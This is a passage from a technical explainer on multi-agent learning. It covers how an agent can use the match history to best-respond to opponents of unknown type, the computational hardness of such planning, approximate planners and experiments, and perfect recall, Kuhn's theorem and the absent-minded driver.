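Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 type by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the opponent has so far shown $d$ more heads than tails, then

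$$\frac{b}{1 - b} = 1.5^d.$$

After one head, $b = 0.6$. After heads, heads, tails, $b$ is 0.6 again, so the agent is in the same position as after the single head. It needs only the difference $d$. It should show heads if $d$ is positive and tails if $d$ is negative, and it can show either at a tie. Its expected gain in the current round is $0.2\,|2b - 1|$.

| Round | What the agent has seen | Expected gain |
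|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | one coin | 0.04 |
| 3 | two coins | 0.04 |
| 4 | three coins | 0.0592 |
| 26 | 25 coins | 0.138 |

The gain doesn't rise from round 2 to round 3, because the second coin either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and following the first coin is a best choice either way. The third coin can change the choice if it and the second both disagree with the first. After three coins the majority indicates the right type with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$, so the gain is $0.2 \times (0.648 - 0.352) = 0.0592$.

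An agent that follows the majority of only the last few coins does worse:

| Agent | Expected discounted total |
|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 0 |
| Follows the last coin | 0.36 |
| Follows the majority of the last 3 | 0.50 |
| Follows the majority of the last 9 | 0.67 |
| Follows the majority of all coins | 0.76 |
| Knows the type from the start | 2 |

No window of fixed length is enough for a best response, because $d$ can grow without limit. This holds even though a $K$-memory policy sees its own recent moves and could use them to record information about earlier rounds. Suppose that a $K$-memory policy were a best response. After the opponent shows $2K$ heads followed by $K$ tails, heads are ahead, so the policy must show heads. The last $K$ rounds then contain only tails from the opponent and only heads from the agent. If the opponent instead shows $K$ heads followed by $K$ tails, the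 counts are tied, but the last $K$ rounds look the same, so the policy shows heads again. If the opponent then shows another tail, the last $K$ rounds still look the same, so the policy shows heads although tails are now ahead, which contradicts the assumption that it is a best response.

Limited memory can still get close. Every $K$-memory policy is a finite automaton, and statisticians have studied for decades how well such automata can tell two distributions apart. According to *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020), the question grew out of Herbert Robbins's problem of how a gambler with limited memory should choose between two coins of unknown bias. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover later found the smallest error that an automaton with $S$ states can achieve. As *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) recounts, this error shrinks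 exponentially as $S$ grows but never reaches zero. For coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.4, Hellman and Cover's formula gives a long-run error of 40% with two states, 23% with four and 5.5% with eight.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes an automaton that moves one state up on each head and one state down on each tail, between a top and a bottom state. Once it reaches either end, it leaves only with a small probability when contrary evidence arrives, so it spends most of its time at the ends, where it is least often wrong. The randomness matters because, for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic automaton does hardly better than guessing while a randomised one of the same size almost never errs. Cover had earlier found a four-state machine whose error goes to zero, but its rule changes with time, so it also needs a clock, which takes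 unlimited memory because its count keeps growing.

The difference $d$ is enough only because the two biases are symmetric around one half. If the types show heads with probability 0.8 and 0.5, a head multiplies the odds by 1.6 and a tail multiplies them by 0.4, so the agent needs the counts of both heads and tails. These two counts are enough even with infinitely many types. If the agent initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after $h$ heads in $n$ rounds it expects heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$. *Belief Learning* notes that this is a version of fictitious play, a learning rule that predicts an opponent's next move from the frequencies of its past moves.

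### Evidence that the agent has to pay for

In matching pennies, the agent sees the opponent's coin whichever side it shows itself, and its action does not affect later rounds, so it can maximise the expected gain of the current round. In games with several states, the agent's moves also determine where it sees the opponents act. In *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) split the value of an action into its value under the current estimates and the value, for later decisions, of the information it yields, including information about the other agents' strategies.

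Garrido-Merchán calculates the second part for an agent that has three pulls on two slot machines. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability, and the agent initially considers all values equally likely. Both machines have the same expected payout on the first pull. Always choosing the known machine earns 1.5 on average, but trying the unknown one first earns 1.667, because the agent can keep playing it if it pays and switch if it doesn't. The agent would face the same choice if the unknown machine were replaced by a state it could visit or avoid, where another agent may or may not help it.

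The belief Bellman equation includes the value of information because $b'$ appears on its right-hand side. Zhu and Lin also describe a planner that needs less computation but leaves this value out. It averages the transitions and rewards over the current belief and solves the resulting ordinary MDP, holding the belief fixed while it looks ahead. It may update the belief and plan again after each real move, but its plans never account for the information a move would provide. If the known slot machine paid out with probability 0.52, this planner would choose it every time and never learn about the other. It would earn 1.56, while the best policy, which starts with the unknown machine, would earn 1.69.

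### A type drawn once is not a type drawn every round

A planner that holds its belief fixed acts as if the opponent drew a new type at every step. In game theorists' terms, it replaces a mixed strategy with a behavioural one. If the opponent follows policy $\pi^\theta$ with probability $p_\theta$, the behavioural strategy obtained by mixing at every step is

$$\omega(a_{-i} \mid s) = \sum_\theta p_\theta\, \pi^\theta_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

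Zhu and Lin call this the behavioural strategy induced by the mixed one. Their paper on constant-memory strategies includes a proof that, in a repeated game with stationary types, an agent has the same expected return against the mixed strategy and the induced one. They start from "any arbitrary policy" for the agent, but then write it as $\pi_i(a_i)$, a single distribution over actions used in every round. The result is correct for such a policy. If the agent expects $r_\theta$ per round against type $\theta$, its total against the mixed opponent is $\sum_\theta p_\theta\, r_\theta / (1 - \gamma)$. Its total against the induced opponent is the same because the expected reward is linear in the opponent's probabilities. The argument also covers a policy that changes with the round number, since the agent's action is still independent of the type.

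The argument fails once the agent reacts to what it has seen. The mixed opponent, which always shows heads or always shows tails, induces a behavioural strategy that tosses a fair coin in every round. Copying the opponent's first coin earns 0 against the fair coin, like every other policy, but 9 against the mixed opponent. Zhu and Lin remark that if a mixed strategy could be turned into a single constant-memory strategy, the best response to it would be constant-memory too. In a repeated game, applying this remark to their theorem would make a stationary policy a best response to the mixed opponent, but a stationary policy earns 0 and copying earns 9. Zhu and Lin state in their 2026 conference abstract that the equivalence "happens to hold for repeated games with stationary strategies", which is right as long as the modelling agent's strategy is stationary too.

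In games with several states, the two opponents can give different returns even to a stationary agent. Zhu and Lin prove this in general, and the single-lane bridge provides an example. Suppose the other driver is either patient and always waits, or pushy and always goes, each with probability one half. The induced driver instead tosses a fair coin at every step. With the payoffs from before, three responses compare as follows:

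| Response on the contested bridge | Patient or pushy throughout | Fair coin at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 4.50 | 8.18 |
| Go with probability 0.17 at every step | 6.77 | 6.79 |
| Wait once, then go until across | 9.00 | 4.50 |

The order of the three responses is reversed. If the bridge is still contested after one wait, the other driver must be patient, and the agent can go safely. Against the coin-tossing driver, the same observation doesn't help the agent predict the driver's next move. The agent's chance of still being at the bridge depends on the driver's type, so averaging the types' action probabilities state by state gives the wrong probabilities.

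The middle row shows roughly the best that a stationary policy can do against a driver of unknown type. The best one has to randomise, because always waiting never gets past a patient driver and always going never gets past a pushy one. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues with the same finding for partially observable problems, where the best memoryless policy may need randomness and may still do worse than a policy that uses the history. On the bridge, the agent can use the time step instead of the history, because a pushy driver would already have cleared the way by the second step.

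The mixed opponent has a correct behavioural counterpart, but that counterpart must remember past play. *Belief Learning* calls it the reduced form of the agent's belief, and its existence is a form of Kuhn's theorem on mixed and behavioural strategies. For the opponent that always shows heads or always shows tails, the reduced form tosses a fair coin in the first round and repeats the result forever. For the types that show heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4, it shows heads with probability 0.5 in the first round, 0.52 after one head and 0.54 after two. No agent can tell the reduced form from the mixed opponent, however it plays. So an agent that is unsure which of several memoryless opponents it faces is in the same position as one facing a single opponent who remembers the whole match.

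Two agents can't both be right to model each other as stationary. According to *Belief Learning*, an agent that believes its opponent shows heads with some fixed unknown probability, and responds optimally, won't itself play with a fixed probability unless one of its actions is always at least as good as the others. Longer memories don't remove the problem in the repeated games the entry considers. If each agent believes that the other remembers only the last $K$ rounds, its best response needs a memory of more than $K$ rounds.

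## How hard is it to use the history well, and how much does it gain?

The belief Bellman equation defines the best response to opponents of unknown type, but solving it can take far more computation than the agent has available. Solving it also requires knowing how each type plays. An agent without this knowledge has to learn it by playing, which can take millions of matches. In practice, designers use approximations, and experiments give some idea of how much an agent still gains from what it remembers.

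### Computing a best response

In their 2026 conference abstract, Zhu and Lin measure how hard it is to use the history well by comparing this problem with another through two reductions. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so any method that solves the second also solves the first.

The first reduction turns a game against opponents who each draw a $K$-memory policy before the match into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. As with stationary types, only the types are hidden, so the result is a contextual MDP, but the visible state now includes the last $K$ rounds. The second reduction goes the other way, turning any contextual MDP into a game against an opponent who draws a stationary policy. Together, they imply that responding to a mixture of $K$-memory policies is as hard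 as solving contextual MDPs, and that the opponents' memory adds difficulty only by enlarging the state.

The proof of the second reduction in Zhu and Lin's full paper needs a repair. If there are more contexts than states, their opponent's move has to depend on the agent's move in the same round, which no stationary policy allows. Liu and colleagues avoid this by letting the opponent move one step later, when the state already shows the agent's action, so the result still holds.

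Zhu and Lin warn that best responses to mixed opponents are "possibly even not computable". The concern comes from a theorem by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon, who proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy earns at least a given amount. The theorem doesn't automatically cover contextual MDPs, which are a special case of POMDPs and may be easier. Zhu and Lin rely on a common conjecture that contextual MDPs are not much easier than POMDPs in general.

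The theorem also concerns only exact answers. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, rewards after step $n$ change the discounted total by at most $10 \times 0.9^n$. Planning for 66 steps and ignoring the rest therefore gives the optimal value to within 0.01. A program can always do this calculation, because there are only finitely many histories of 66 steps. By planning further and further ahead, it can also determine whether the optimal value is above or below a given number, but if the two are equal, it never stops.

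Using the history well can take too much computation in practice, even when a program could do it in principle. Matching pennies has about $5 \times 10^{39}$ histories of 66 rounds. Stationary types make the problem much smaller, because the agent's belief depends only on how often the opponent has made each move in each state. After 66 rounds of matching pennies, the agent can hold at most 67 different beliefs. For a game of fixed size, the number of possible counts grows only polynomially with the length of the match, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of states or opponents.

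The results are firmer for matches of fixed length. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study an agent that faces one of several possible environments and wants to do as well as possible in the worst of them. If the environments are MDPs with the same states and actions, as they are for a list of stationary types, finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Writing out such a policy can take exponential space, because it needs an instruction for every possible history, but a program can go through the histories one at a time and reuse its memory.

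Bovy and colleagues also consider an agent that may use only the current state and the time step. Its policy is a short list of probabilities, and its return in each environment is a polynomial in them. Finding a good policy then means finding real numbers that satisfy polynomial inequalities. They prove that the agent's problem is as hard as any problem of this form, and so at least NP-hard. An agent that ignores the history can therefore lose reward and still face a hard planning problem.

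Planning is easier if the game and all the types are deterministic. Any deterministic plan then leads to one sequence of events for each combination of types, so the plan can be written as one list of actions per combination. A program can check such a plan quickly, which puts the problem in NP. Bovy and colleagues prove that deterministic problems are still in NP when the goal is a worst-case guarantee instead of a good average.

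A worst-case guarantee can require a different policy, however. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows either heads in every round or tails in every round. An agent that starts with heads and then copies the opponent's first coin earns 10 against one type and 8 against the other. An agent that tosses a coin for its first move and then copies in the same way earns 9 in expectation against either type. If the types are equally likely, both agents average 9, but the second has the better guarantee.

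For some long-run goals, such as eventually reaching a target or returning to it infinitely often, a hidden type is provably easier to handle than partial observability in general. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that approximates the best success probability a policy can guarantee across a set of possible MDPs. The algorithm may need a doubly exponential amount of memory, but no algorithm can do the same for POMDPs. This is a reason not to assume that contextual MDPs inherit every negative result about POMDPs, although it doesn't settle the question for discounted rewards.

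One example is a shuffled deck with one card missing. The agent can look at the top card, after which the deck is reshuffled, or it can name the missing card and end the game. If it keeps looking until it has seen 51 different cards, which takes about 230 draws on average, it wins with probability 1. If the deck instead has one card twice, the agent can never identify that card for certain, but naming the card it has seen most often after many draws is almost always right. The first deck is like an opponent that always shows heads or always shows tails, and the second is like one that shows heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a prize 230 steps away is worth almost nothing, so the agent would guess much earlier.

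### Learning how the types play

In the setting of Liu and colleagues, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the opponent's policies. It plays $M$ matches of $L$ steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It sees the opponent's actions but not the policy behind them. Its regret is the total by which it falls short of the single policy that would have done best against the policies the opponent used. Unlike policy regret, this measure doesn't account for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

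If the opponent follows the same Markov policy in every match, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with unknown probabilities. Standard algorithms then have regret that grows roughly with $\sqrt{M}$, so the average loss per match shrinks towards zero. If the opponent instead draws its policy at random before each match from a set of $L$ Markov policies that the agent doesn't know, there are games in which every algorithm has regret of at least

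$$c \cdot \frac{\min\{M, 2^L\}}{L}$$

for some constant $c > 0$, even compared with the best Markov policy. In such a game the agent keeps losing an amount on the order of $1/L$ per match until it has played about $2^L$ matches. For matches of 20 steps, that is about a million.

Using the history well is hard for the agent because the evidence lies in patterns within matches. Suppose that in each match of matching pennies the opponent is equally likely to be a type that shows heads with probability 0.6 or a type that shows heads with probability 0.4. Over many matches, half of all coins are heads, just as with a fair coin. The only sign of the two types is that two coins from the same match agree 52% of the time instead of 50%. If each match lasts two rounds, this difference takes 2,500 matches to reach two standard errors.

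With more types, the pattern can extend over the whole match. Suppose the agent must enter a secret six-digit code to open a door. A screen shows each digit and its position, so both are part of the state. After each digit, a guard either ends the match or lets the agent continue. If there is only one guard, who ends the match at the first wrong digit and opens the door after six right ones, the agent can find the code digit by digit. It needs at most 54 failed matches, nine for each digit.

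Now suppose there are seven guards, one of whom is drawn at random for each match. Guard 1 behaves as before. Guards 2 to 7 never open the door. Each such guard $g$ ignores all digits before position $g-1$, ends the match if the digit in position $g-1$ is right, and ends it at any wrong digit after that position.

At each position, exactly one of the guards who could still be on duty ends the match, whatever digit the agent enters. For example, guard 2 ends the match if the first digit is right, and guard 1 ends it if that digit is wrong. The match therefore ends after the first digit with probability 1/7, after the second with probability 1/6 if it gets that far, and so on. The door opens only if guard 1 is on duty and all six digits are right. There are a million codes, and only one match in seven reaches the end, so the agent needs about 3.5 million matches on average to find the right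 code.

None of these guards has any memory, since they react only to what the screen shows. An agent that knew their policies could read off the code immediately, so the difficulty here is in learning rather than planning.

The guards react to the agent's moves like the opponent in a game that Liu and colleagues construct from a latent MDP. If the latent MDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of 0 or 1, the game has $SA + S$ states, $2S$ opponent actions and twice as many steps. An earlier lower bound for latent MDPs therefore applies to games as well. The bound is for the worst case, and Liu and colleagues note that learning in latent MDPs has better guarantees under further assumptions.

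Learning also becomes easier if the opponent reveals its policy after each match. Liu and colleagues present an algorithm that gives more weight to the policies in a given set that would have done well against the opponent policies revealed so far. Its regret relative to the best Markov policy grows only with $\sqrt{M}$, even if the opponent's policies use the full history. A second algorithm achieves the same growth relative to the best history-dependent policy, provided the opponent uses only a few different policies.

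If the opponent can use exponentially many policies, no algorithm can do this. Liu and colleagues prove it with an example in which both players show coins for $L$ rounds and the agent earns 1 if their last coins are the same. The opponent chooses all its coins at random before the match, so no agent can expect to win more than half the time. But after 1,000 matches of 20 rounds, nearly every match has begun with a different sequence of 19 coins, so some history-dependent policy, chosen with hindsight, would have predicted almost every last coin. The agent's regret is large more because the benchmark is unreasonable than because the agent learns poorly.

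Computation remains a problem even when the agent has ample information. Liu and colleagues consider an agent that knows the game, faces a small known set of Markov policies and sees the opponent's policy after every match. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee regret that grows substantially more slowly than $M$, unless all problems in NP have efficient randomised algorithms. Zhu and Lin's modelling agent starts with a list of types and a known game, so it avoids the learning problem but still faces the computational one.

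### Approximate planners

Zhu and Lin arrange the approximations by how many steps ahead the planner takes changes in its belief into account. The simplest planner holds its belief fixed while it looks ahead. Replanning after each real move can make up for much of what this ignores. On the single-lane bridge, with a driver who is equally likely to be patient or pushy, its first plan is to wait. If it never updates its belief, it keeps waiting and earns 4.50 on average, but if it updates after the first wait, it then goes and earns 9.00.

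A second approximation, called QMDP, first solves the MDP for each combination of types as if the agent knew it. Let $Q^\theta(s, a_i)$ be the value of taking action $a_i$ in state $s$ and then playing optimally against $\theta$. QMDP averages these values over the current belief and chooses the best action:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_i} \sum_\theta b_t(\theta)\, Q^\theta(s_t, a_i).$$

QMDP in effect assumes that the agent will know the types for certain after its current move. It therefore assigns no value to gaining information, and it overestimates how well the agent will do. It also has to solve a separate MDP for each combination of types, which would be 614,125 MDPs in the setting with three opponents and 85 types each.

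A third approach updates the belief during the first few steps of the look-ahead and then switches to an estimate that takes less computation, such as one from a plan with a fixed belief. It ignores only information that arrives after those first steps. The earlier example with two slot machines and three pulls shows how the approaches differ if the known machine pays out with probability 0.52.

| Planner | Return it expects | Return it earns on average |
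|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief, replanning after each pull | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| QMDP | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| One step with belief updates, then fixed belief | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Exact solution | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Like the fixed-belief planner, QMDP never tries the unknown machine. One step of look-ahead with belief updates is enough to justify trying it. If the agent first had to use a pull to walk over to the unknown machine, one step would not be enough, because the first observation would come after that step.

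Looking further ahead also makes the planner depend less on its estimate of what comes afterwards. Each step multiplies the error of that estimate by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, seven steps are enough to halve it. But each extra step also multiplies the work. According to Zhu and Lin, a full search has to consider every combination of the agent's actions, the opponents' types and the opponents' actions at each step. With three opponents, 85 possible types for each and five actions per agent, that is about 384 million combinations per step. If the beliefs about different opponents are independent, the search can average over each opponent's types separately, which leaves 625 joint actions per step. With 20 agents, however, there are about $10^{14}$ joint actions, and the planner has to sample.

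### Route planning with 2 to 50 agents

Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners, not including QMDP, on their grid task. The score is the average number of steps to the goal, so lower is better. A collision is scored as the maximum number of steps in a match, which ranges from 32 on the smallest map to 256 on the largest. The planners faced three groups of opponents. The first contained mostly goal-seeking agents, some of which moved at random part of the time or avoided collisions. The second contained agents that sometimes chased the modelling agent. In the third, all agents used the same planner.

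On the smallest map, with two agents, a planner that kept its initial belief for the whole match scored 6.62 against goal-seeking opponents. When it updated its belief and replanned after each move, it scored 4.76, close to the 4.16 steps it would need on an empty map. When both agents used the same planner, updating improved the score from 9.35 to 4.96. Against chasers, updating made almost no difference (5.00 and 4.96). The standard deviations are large (7.85 without updating and 2.91 with it against goal-seekers) because a few failed matches dominate the averages. About 7 fewer failures per 100 matches would explain the whole gain from 6.62 to 4.76.

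Those two planners solve an MDP over all the agents' positions, which soon becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. Another pair of planners allows the same comparison on every map. Each guesses the opponents' goals from the belief, computes collision-free paths for all agents and follows its own path.

| Map | Goal-seekers, belief fixed | Goal-seekers, belief updated | Chasers, belief fixed | Chasers, belief updated |
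|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 2 agents | 6.85 | 6.09 | 12.30 | 11.81 |
| 12×12, 2 agents | 9.48 | 8.74 | 17.28 | 16.77 |
| 12×12, 4 agents | 13.04 | 11.50 | 20.06 | 19.71 |
| 18×18, 20 agents | 86.14 | 71.56 | 91.89 | 90.82 |
| 32×32, 50 agents | 187.32 | 163.06 | 182.22 | 188.22 |

Updating the belief improved the score by 8% to 17% against goal-seekers. Against chasers, the result ranged from 4% better to 3% worse. A chaser is still a stationary opponent, since the state includes everyone's position. But the modelling agent considers only types that head for a fixed cell, so its belief can never settle on the chaser's true policy.

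These planners performed poorly overall, partly because they rely on the other agents to follow the computed paths. Zhu and Lin also tested tree search, which looks several moves ahead using a belief about the opponents and uses the collision-free paths only to estimate what happens afterwards. They compared it with two much simpler planners. The first rules out every move that could lead to an immediate collision and takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal. The second does the same but also treats a nearby agent that has stood still for a long time as an obstacle and finds a way around it.

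| Map and opponents | Avoid collisions | Avoid collisions and parked agents | Best tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, goal-seekers | 13.53 | 8.44 | 8.26 |
| 4 agents, chasers | 11.43 | 11.76 | 13.65 |
| 20 agents, goal-seekers | 73.92 | 35.52 | 56.04 |
| 20 agents, chasers | 40.26 | 40.62 | 64.02 |
| 50 agents, goal-seekers | 111.80 | 74.60 | 119.26 |
| 50 agents, chasers | 79.42 | 79.84 | 132.87 |

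The simple planner beat tree search against chasers on all of these maps. It doesn't need a correct model of the opponents because it prepares for any move they could make next. With 20 and 50 agents, tree search can examine only a small sample of the possible moves, and the planner that avoids parked agents beat tree search against goal-seekers too. The difference between 8.26 and 8.44 in the first row is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 7.42 and 6.60.

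Noticing that an agent has parked also uses history, but it takes very little computation. On these maps, it improved the score against goal-seekers by between a third and a half. But when all 50 agents used the same planner, avoiding parked agents worsened the average from 76.65 to 209.15, perhaps because agents waiting in a crowd look parked to one another.

### Longer memory in the prisoner's dilemma

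Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, measured the value of a little extra memory more directly. They generated random pairs of 1-memory opponents for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above, and looked for the single policy with the highest average score against the two opponents in each pair. This is the same as facing one opponent that is equally likely to be either type. If the agent knew which one it faced, one round of memory would be enough, by Zhu and Lin's theorem on $K$-memory opponents.

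A 1-memory policy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. The longer-memory policy, called Gambler, also uses the opponent's first two moves and has 17 probabilities, including one for its opening move. Glynatsi and Knight tuned both kinds of policy numerically and estimated Gambler's scores from 200 simulated matches of 500 rounds each. In 152 pairs, Gambler never scored lower than the best 1-memory policy and often scored higher.

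Gambler never did worse, as expected, because it can ignore the opponent's first two moves and play any 1-memory policy. A lower score would have meant that the tuning had failed. It often did better, which is more informative, but small advantages may partly reflect luck, because tuning on simulated scores favours policies that happened to do well.

The extra memory doesn't help against some pairs of opponents. Suppose one opponent always cooperates and the other plays tit-for-tat. The agent can defect until the opponent defects, then cooperate from then on. One round of memory is enough, because the agent can tell from its own last move whether it has already switched. In the long run it earns 5 per round against the first opponent and 3 against the second, the most it could earn against each.

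## What does perfect recall give the agent?

Gambler uses a handful of past moves, while Zhu and Lin's modelling agent has perfect recall and can use the whole match. In game theory, perfect recall means only that an agent never forgets, during a match, anything it once knew. How much this helps depends on what the agent would otherwise forget.

### Perfect recall in a game tree

The mathematician Harold Kuhn defined perfect recall in 1953 for games drawn as trees. Each node is a point where a player or chance moves, and each path from the root is one way the match can go. An information set is a group of nodes that a player can't tell apart when it has to move, so it must choose the same way at all of them.

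For a node $h$, let $\exp_i(h)$ be the list of information sets that player $i$ has passed through on the way to $h$, together with the actions it took there. As Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, put it formally, player $i$ has perfect recall if

$$\exp_i(h) = \exp_i(h') \quad \text{whenever } h \text{ and } h' \text{ lie in the same information set.}$$

If two nodes in the same information set had different lists, the player would have forgotten something that distinguishes them.

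A stochastic game can be drawn as a tree in which the modelling agent moves first in each round and its move is hidden from the others until they have moved. Each node where the agent moves then corresponds to one history $h_t$. If the agent sees every state and every joint action, each of its information sets contains a single node, so it has perfect recall. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, note that perfect recall always holds when the policy takes the history as its input.

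Zhu and Lin therefore assume both that the agent sees the states, its own actions and the opponents' actions, and that it remembers all of them. An agent that never sees the opponents' actions can still have perfect recall, because perfect recall only requires it to remember what it has observed. For example, an agent playing matching pennies might not see the opponent's coins and might learn its payoffs only after the match. It could remember all its own moves and still have no evidence of the opponent's type. Game theorists call this imperfect information. The boundary between imperfect information and imperfect recall is partly a matter of convention, though. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding dummy nodes can turn any game of imperfect information into an equivalent one with only imperfect recall. In effect, the player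 sees the information when it has nothing to decide, and then forgets it.

Perfect recall doesn't give the agent knowledge of its opponents or the computing power to plan well, but its definition does assume that the agent can interpret its own record. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who doesn't realise that this is the 17th exit on the highway. The driver may have forgotten the 16th, or may remember every junction perfectly but be unable to work out which one this is. The paper models both cases as imperfect recall.

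Perfect recall also covers only the current match. A neural network may receive that match's full history and still lose to an opponent it used to beat, because training against newer opponents has changed its weights. Qin and colleagues deal with this by adding a new sub-network for each new opponent and leaving the old ones unchanged. A separate selector network learns which sub-network to use at each point in a match.

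### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy and vice versa. Two strategies are equivalent if every possible course of the match has the same probability under both, whatever the other players do.

To convert a mixed strategy, let $w(f)$ be the probability that the player draws the deterministic policy $f$ before the match. At history $h$, some of these policies agree with the moves that the player has made so far, and the others can't be the one it drew. The behavioural strategy is

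$$\pi(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ agrees with } h,\; f(h) = a} w(f)}{\sum_{f \text{ agrees with } h} w(f)}.$$

For the opponent that always shows heads or always shows tails, this formula gives the reduced form described earlier. Solan relies on the theorem for stochastic games without a fixed end. An agent with perfect recall therefore gains nothing by randomising before the match instead of during it.

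To use the formula, the player must know its own past moves. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, recount that Kuhn also showed perfect recall to be necessary for the equivalence. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the failure with a forgetful penalty taker, who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, but has forgotten the first choice by then. The shot works only if the two choices agree, and the shooter wants to go left and right equally often to keep the goalkeeper guessing. A mixed strategy can do this by drawing "left twice" or "right twice" with equal probability. A behavioural strategy that randomises evenly at each decision makes the two choices disagree half the time. The game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

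The two versions of the other driver on the single-lane bridge weren't interchangeable for the same reason. A stationary opponent can't condition on its own past moves, so it can't choose randomly between "always wait" and "always go" and then stick with that choice.

### Stationary policies and the absent-minded driver

An agent that commits to a stationary policy must act the same way after all histories that end in the same state, which in effect merges them into one information set. A Markov policy that also uses the time step merges these histories only if they have the same length, and a $K$-memory policy merges them only if they share the last $K$ rounds.

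If the match returns to a state, a stationary policy puts two nodes from the same path into one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. Their example is a driver in a bar who is planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, with payoff 0, and the second leads home, with payoff 4. A driver who passes both spends the night at a motel, with payoff 1. At an exit, the driver can't tell whether it is the first or the second.

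If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each junction, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$.

| Plan | Dangerous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always continue | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Toss one coin in the bar and follow it throughout | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin at each junction | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
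| Continue with probability 2/3 at each junction | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Remember the first junction | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |

No deterministic plan without memory earns more than 1, and neither does a mixed strategy, since it only averages such plans. The behavioural strategy does better because its random choices can differ between the two junctions. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell (1957) with the general result that randomising can be strictly better only if the player is absent-minded. Without absentmindedness, the match reaches each information set at most once, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen there, and a single action is at least as good as any mixture. With absentmindedness, the match can reach the same information set twice, so the expected payoff can contain a term such as $p^2$, and the best $p$ may lie strictly between 0 and 1.

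This is also why the best stationary policy on the bridge had to randomise against a driver of unknown type, while a policy with a clock, which isn't absent-minded, didn't have to.

Piccione and Rubinstein found the example paradoxical because the driver seems to have a reason to change plans mid-trip. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so a driver at a junction should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. Given that belief, switching to $p = 1/3$ for the rest of the trip appears to raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who used $p = 1/3$ at both junctions would earn only 1 on average.

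The conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the current action and assumes that any other junction will still be handled with $p = 2/3$. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to deviate. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry likewise conclude that the considerations at the bar and at the junction differ but don't contradict each other. The safest approach for a designer who wants a memoryless agent is to compute the policy before the match and not let the agent revise it at each state.

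### What forgetting costs

Against known stationary opponents, a stationary policy makes the agent absent-minded whenever a state recurs, but the agent loses nothing because it faces the same decision problem each time it visits a given state of the induced MDP. The absent-minded driver's two junctions, by contrast, look the same but lead to different places. If they were different states in a stochastic game, the driver would see which one it was and get home.

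Berker and colleagues measure how much a player loses by forgetting with the value of recall, the ratio of the player's payoff with perfect recall to the payoff without it. They assume payoffs are never negative so that the ratio is meaningful. In the absentminded driver problem, the value of recall is 3. They prove that a single player who plays optimally can lose from forgetting only through absentmindedness or chance moves.

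Forgetting either past choices or the outcomes of chance can, alone, greatly reduce a player's probability of success. A player who must choose left $n/2$ times and then right $n/2$ times, without remembering any previous choice, succeeds with probability at most $2^{-n}$, or one in 1,024 for $n = 10$. A player who sees the outcome of a random draw and must use it twice, but forgets it after the first use, can only guess the second time. With $n$ equally likely outcomes, the guess is right with probability $1/n$.

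A hidden opponent type is a random draw of this kind. Suppose the opponent always plays one of ten numbers, each equally likely, and the agent earns 1 in every round in which it plays the same number. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that forgets the opponent's moves has an expected discounted return of 1. An agent that remembers them can guess in the first round and copy the opponent's number from then on, for an expected return of 9.1. The ratio of the two returns can't exceed 10, because an agent without memory can play one number throughout. More generally, if the draw among $m$ types is the only chance move, Berker and colleagues' bound implies that an agent whose only memory is a clock can earn at least $1/m$ of the return with perfect recall.

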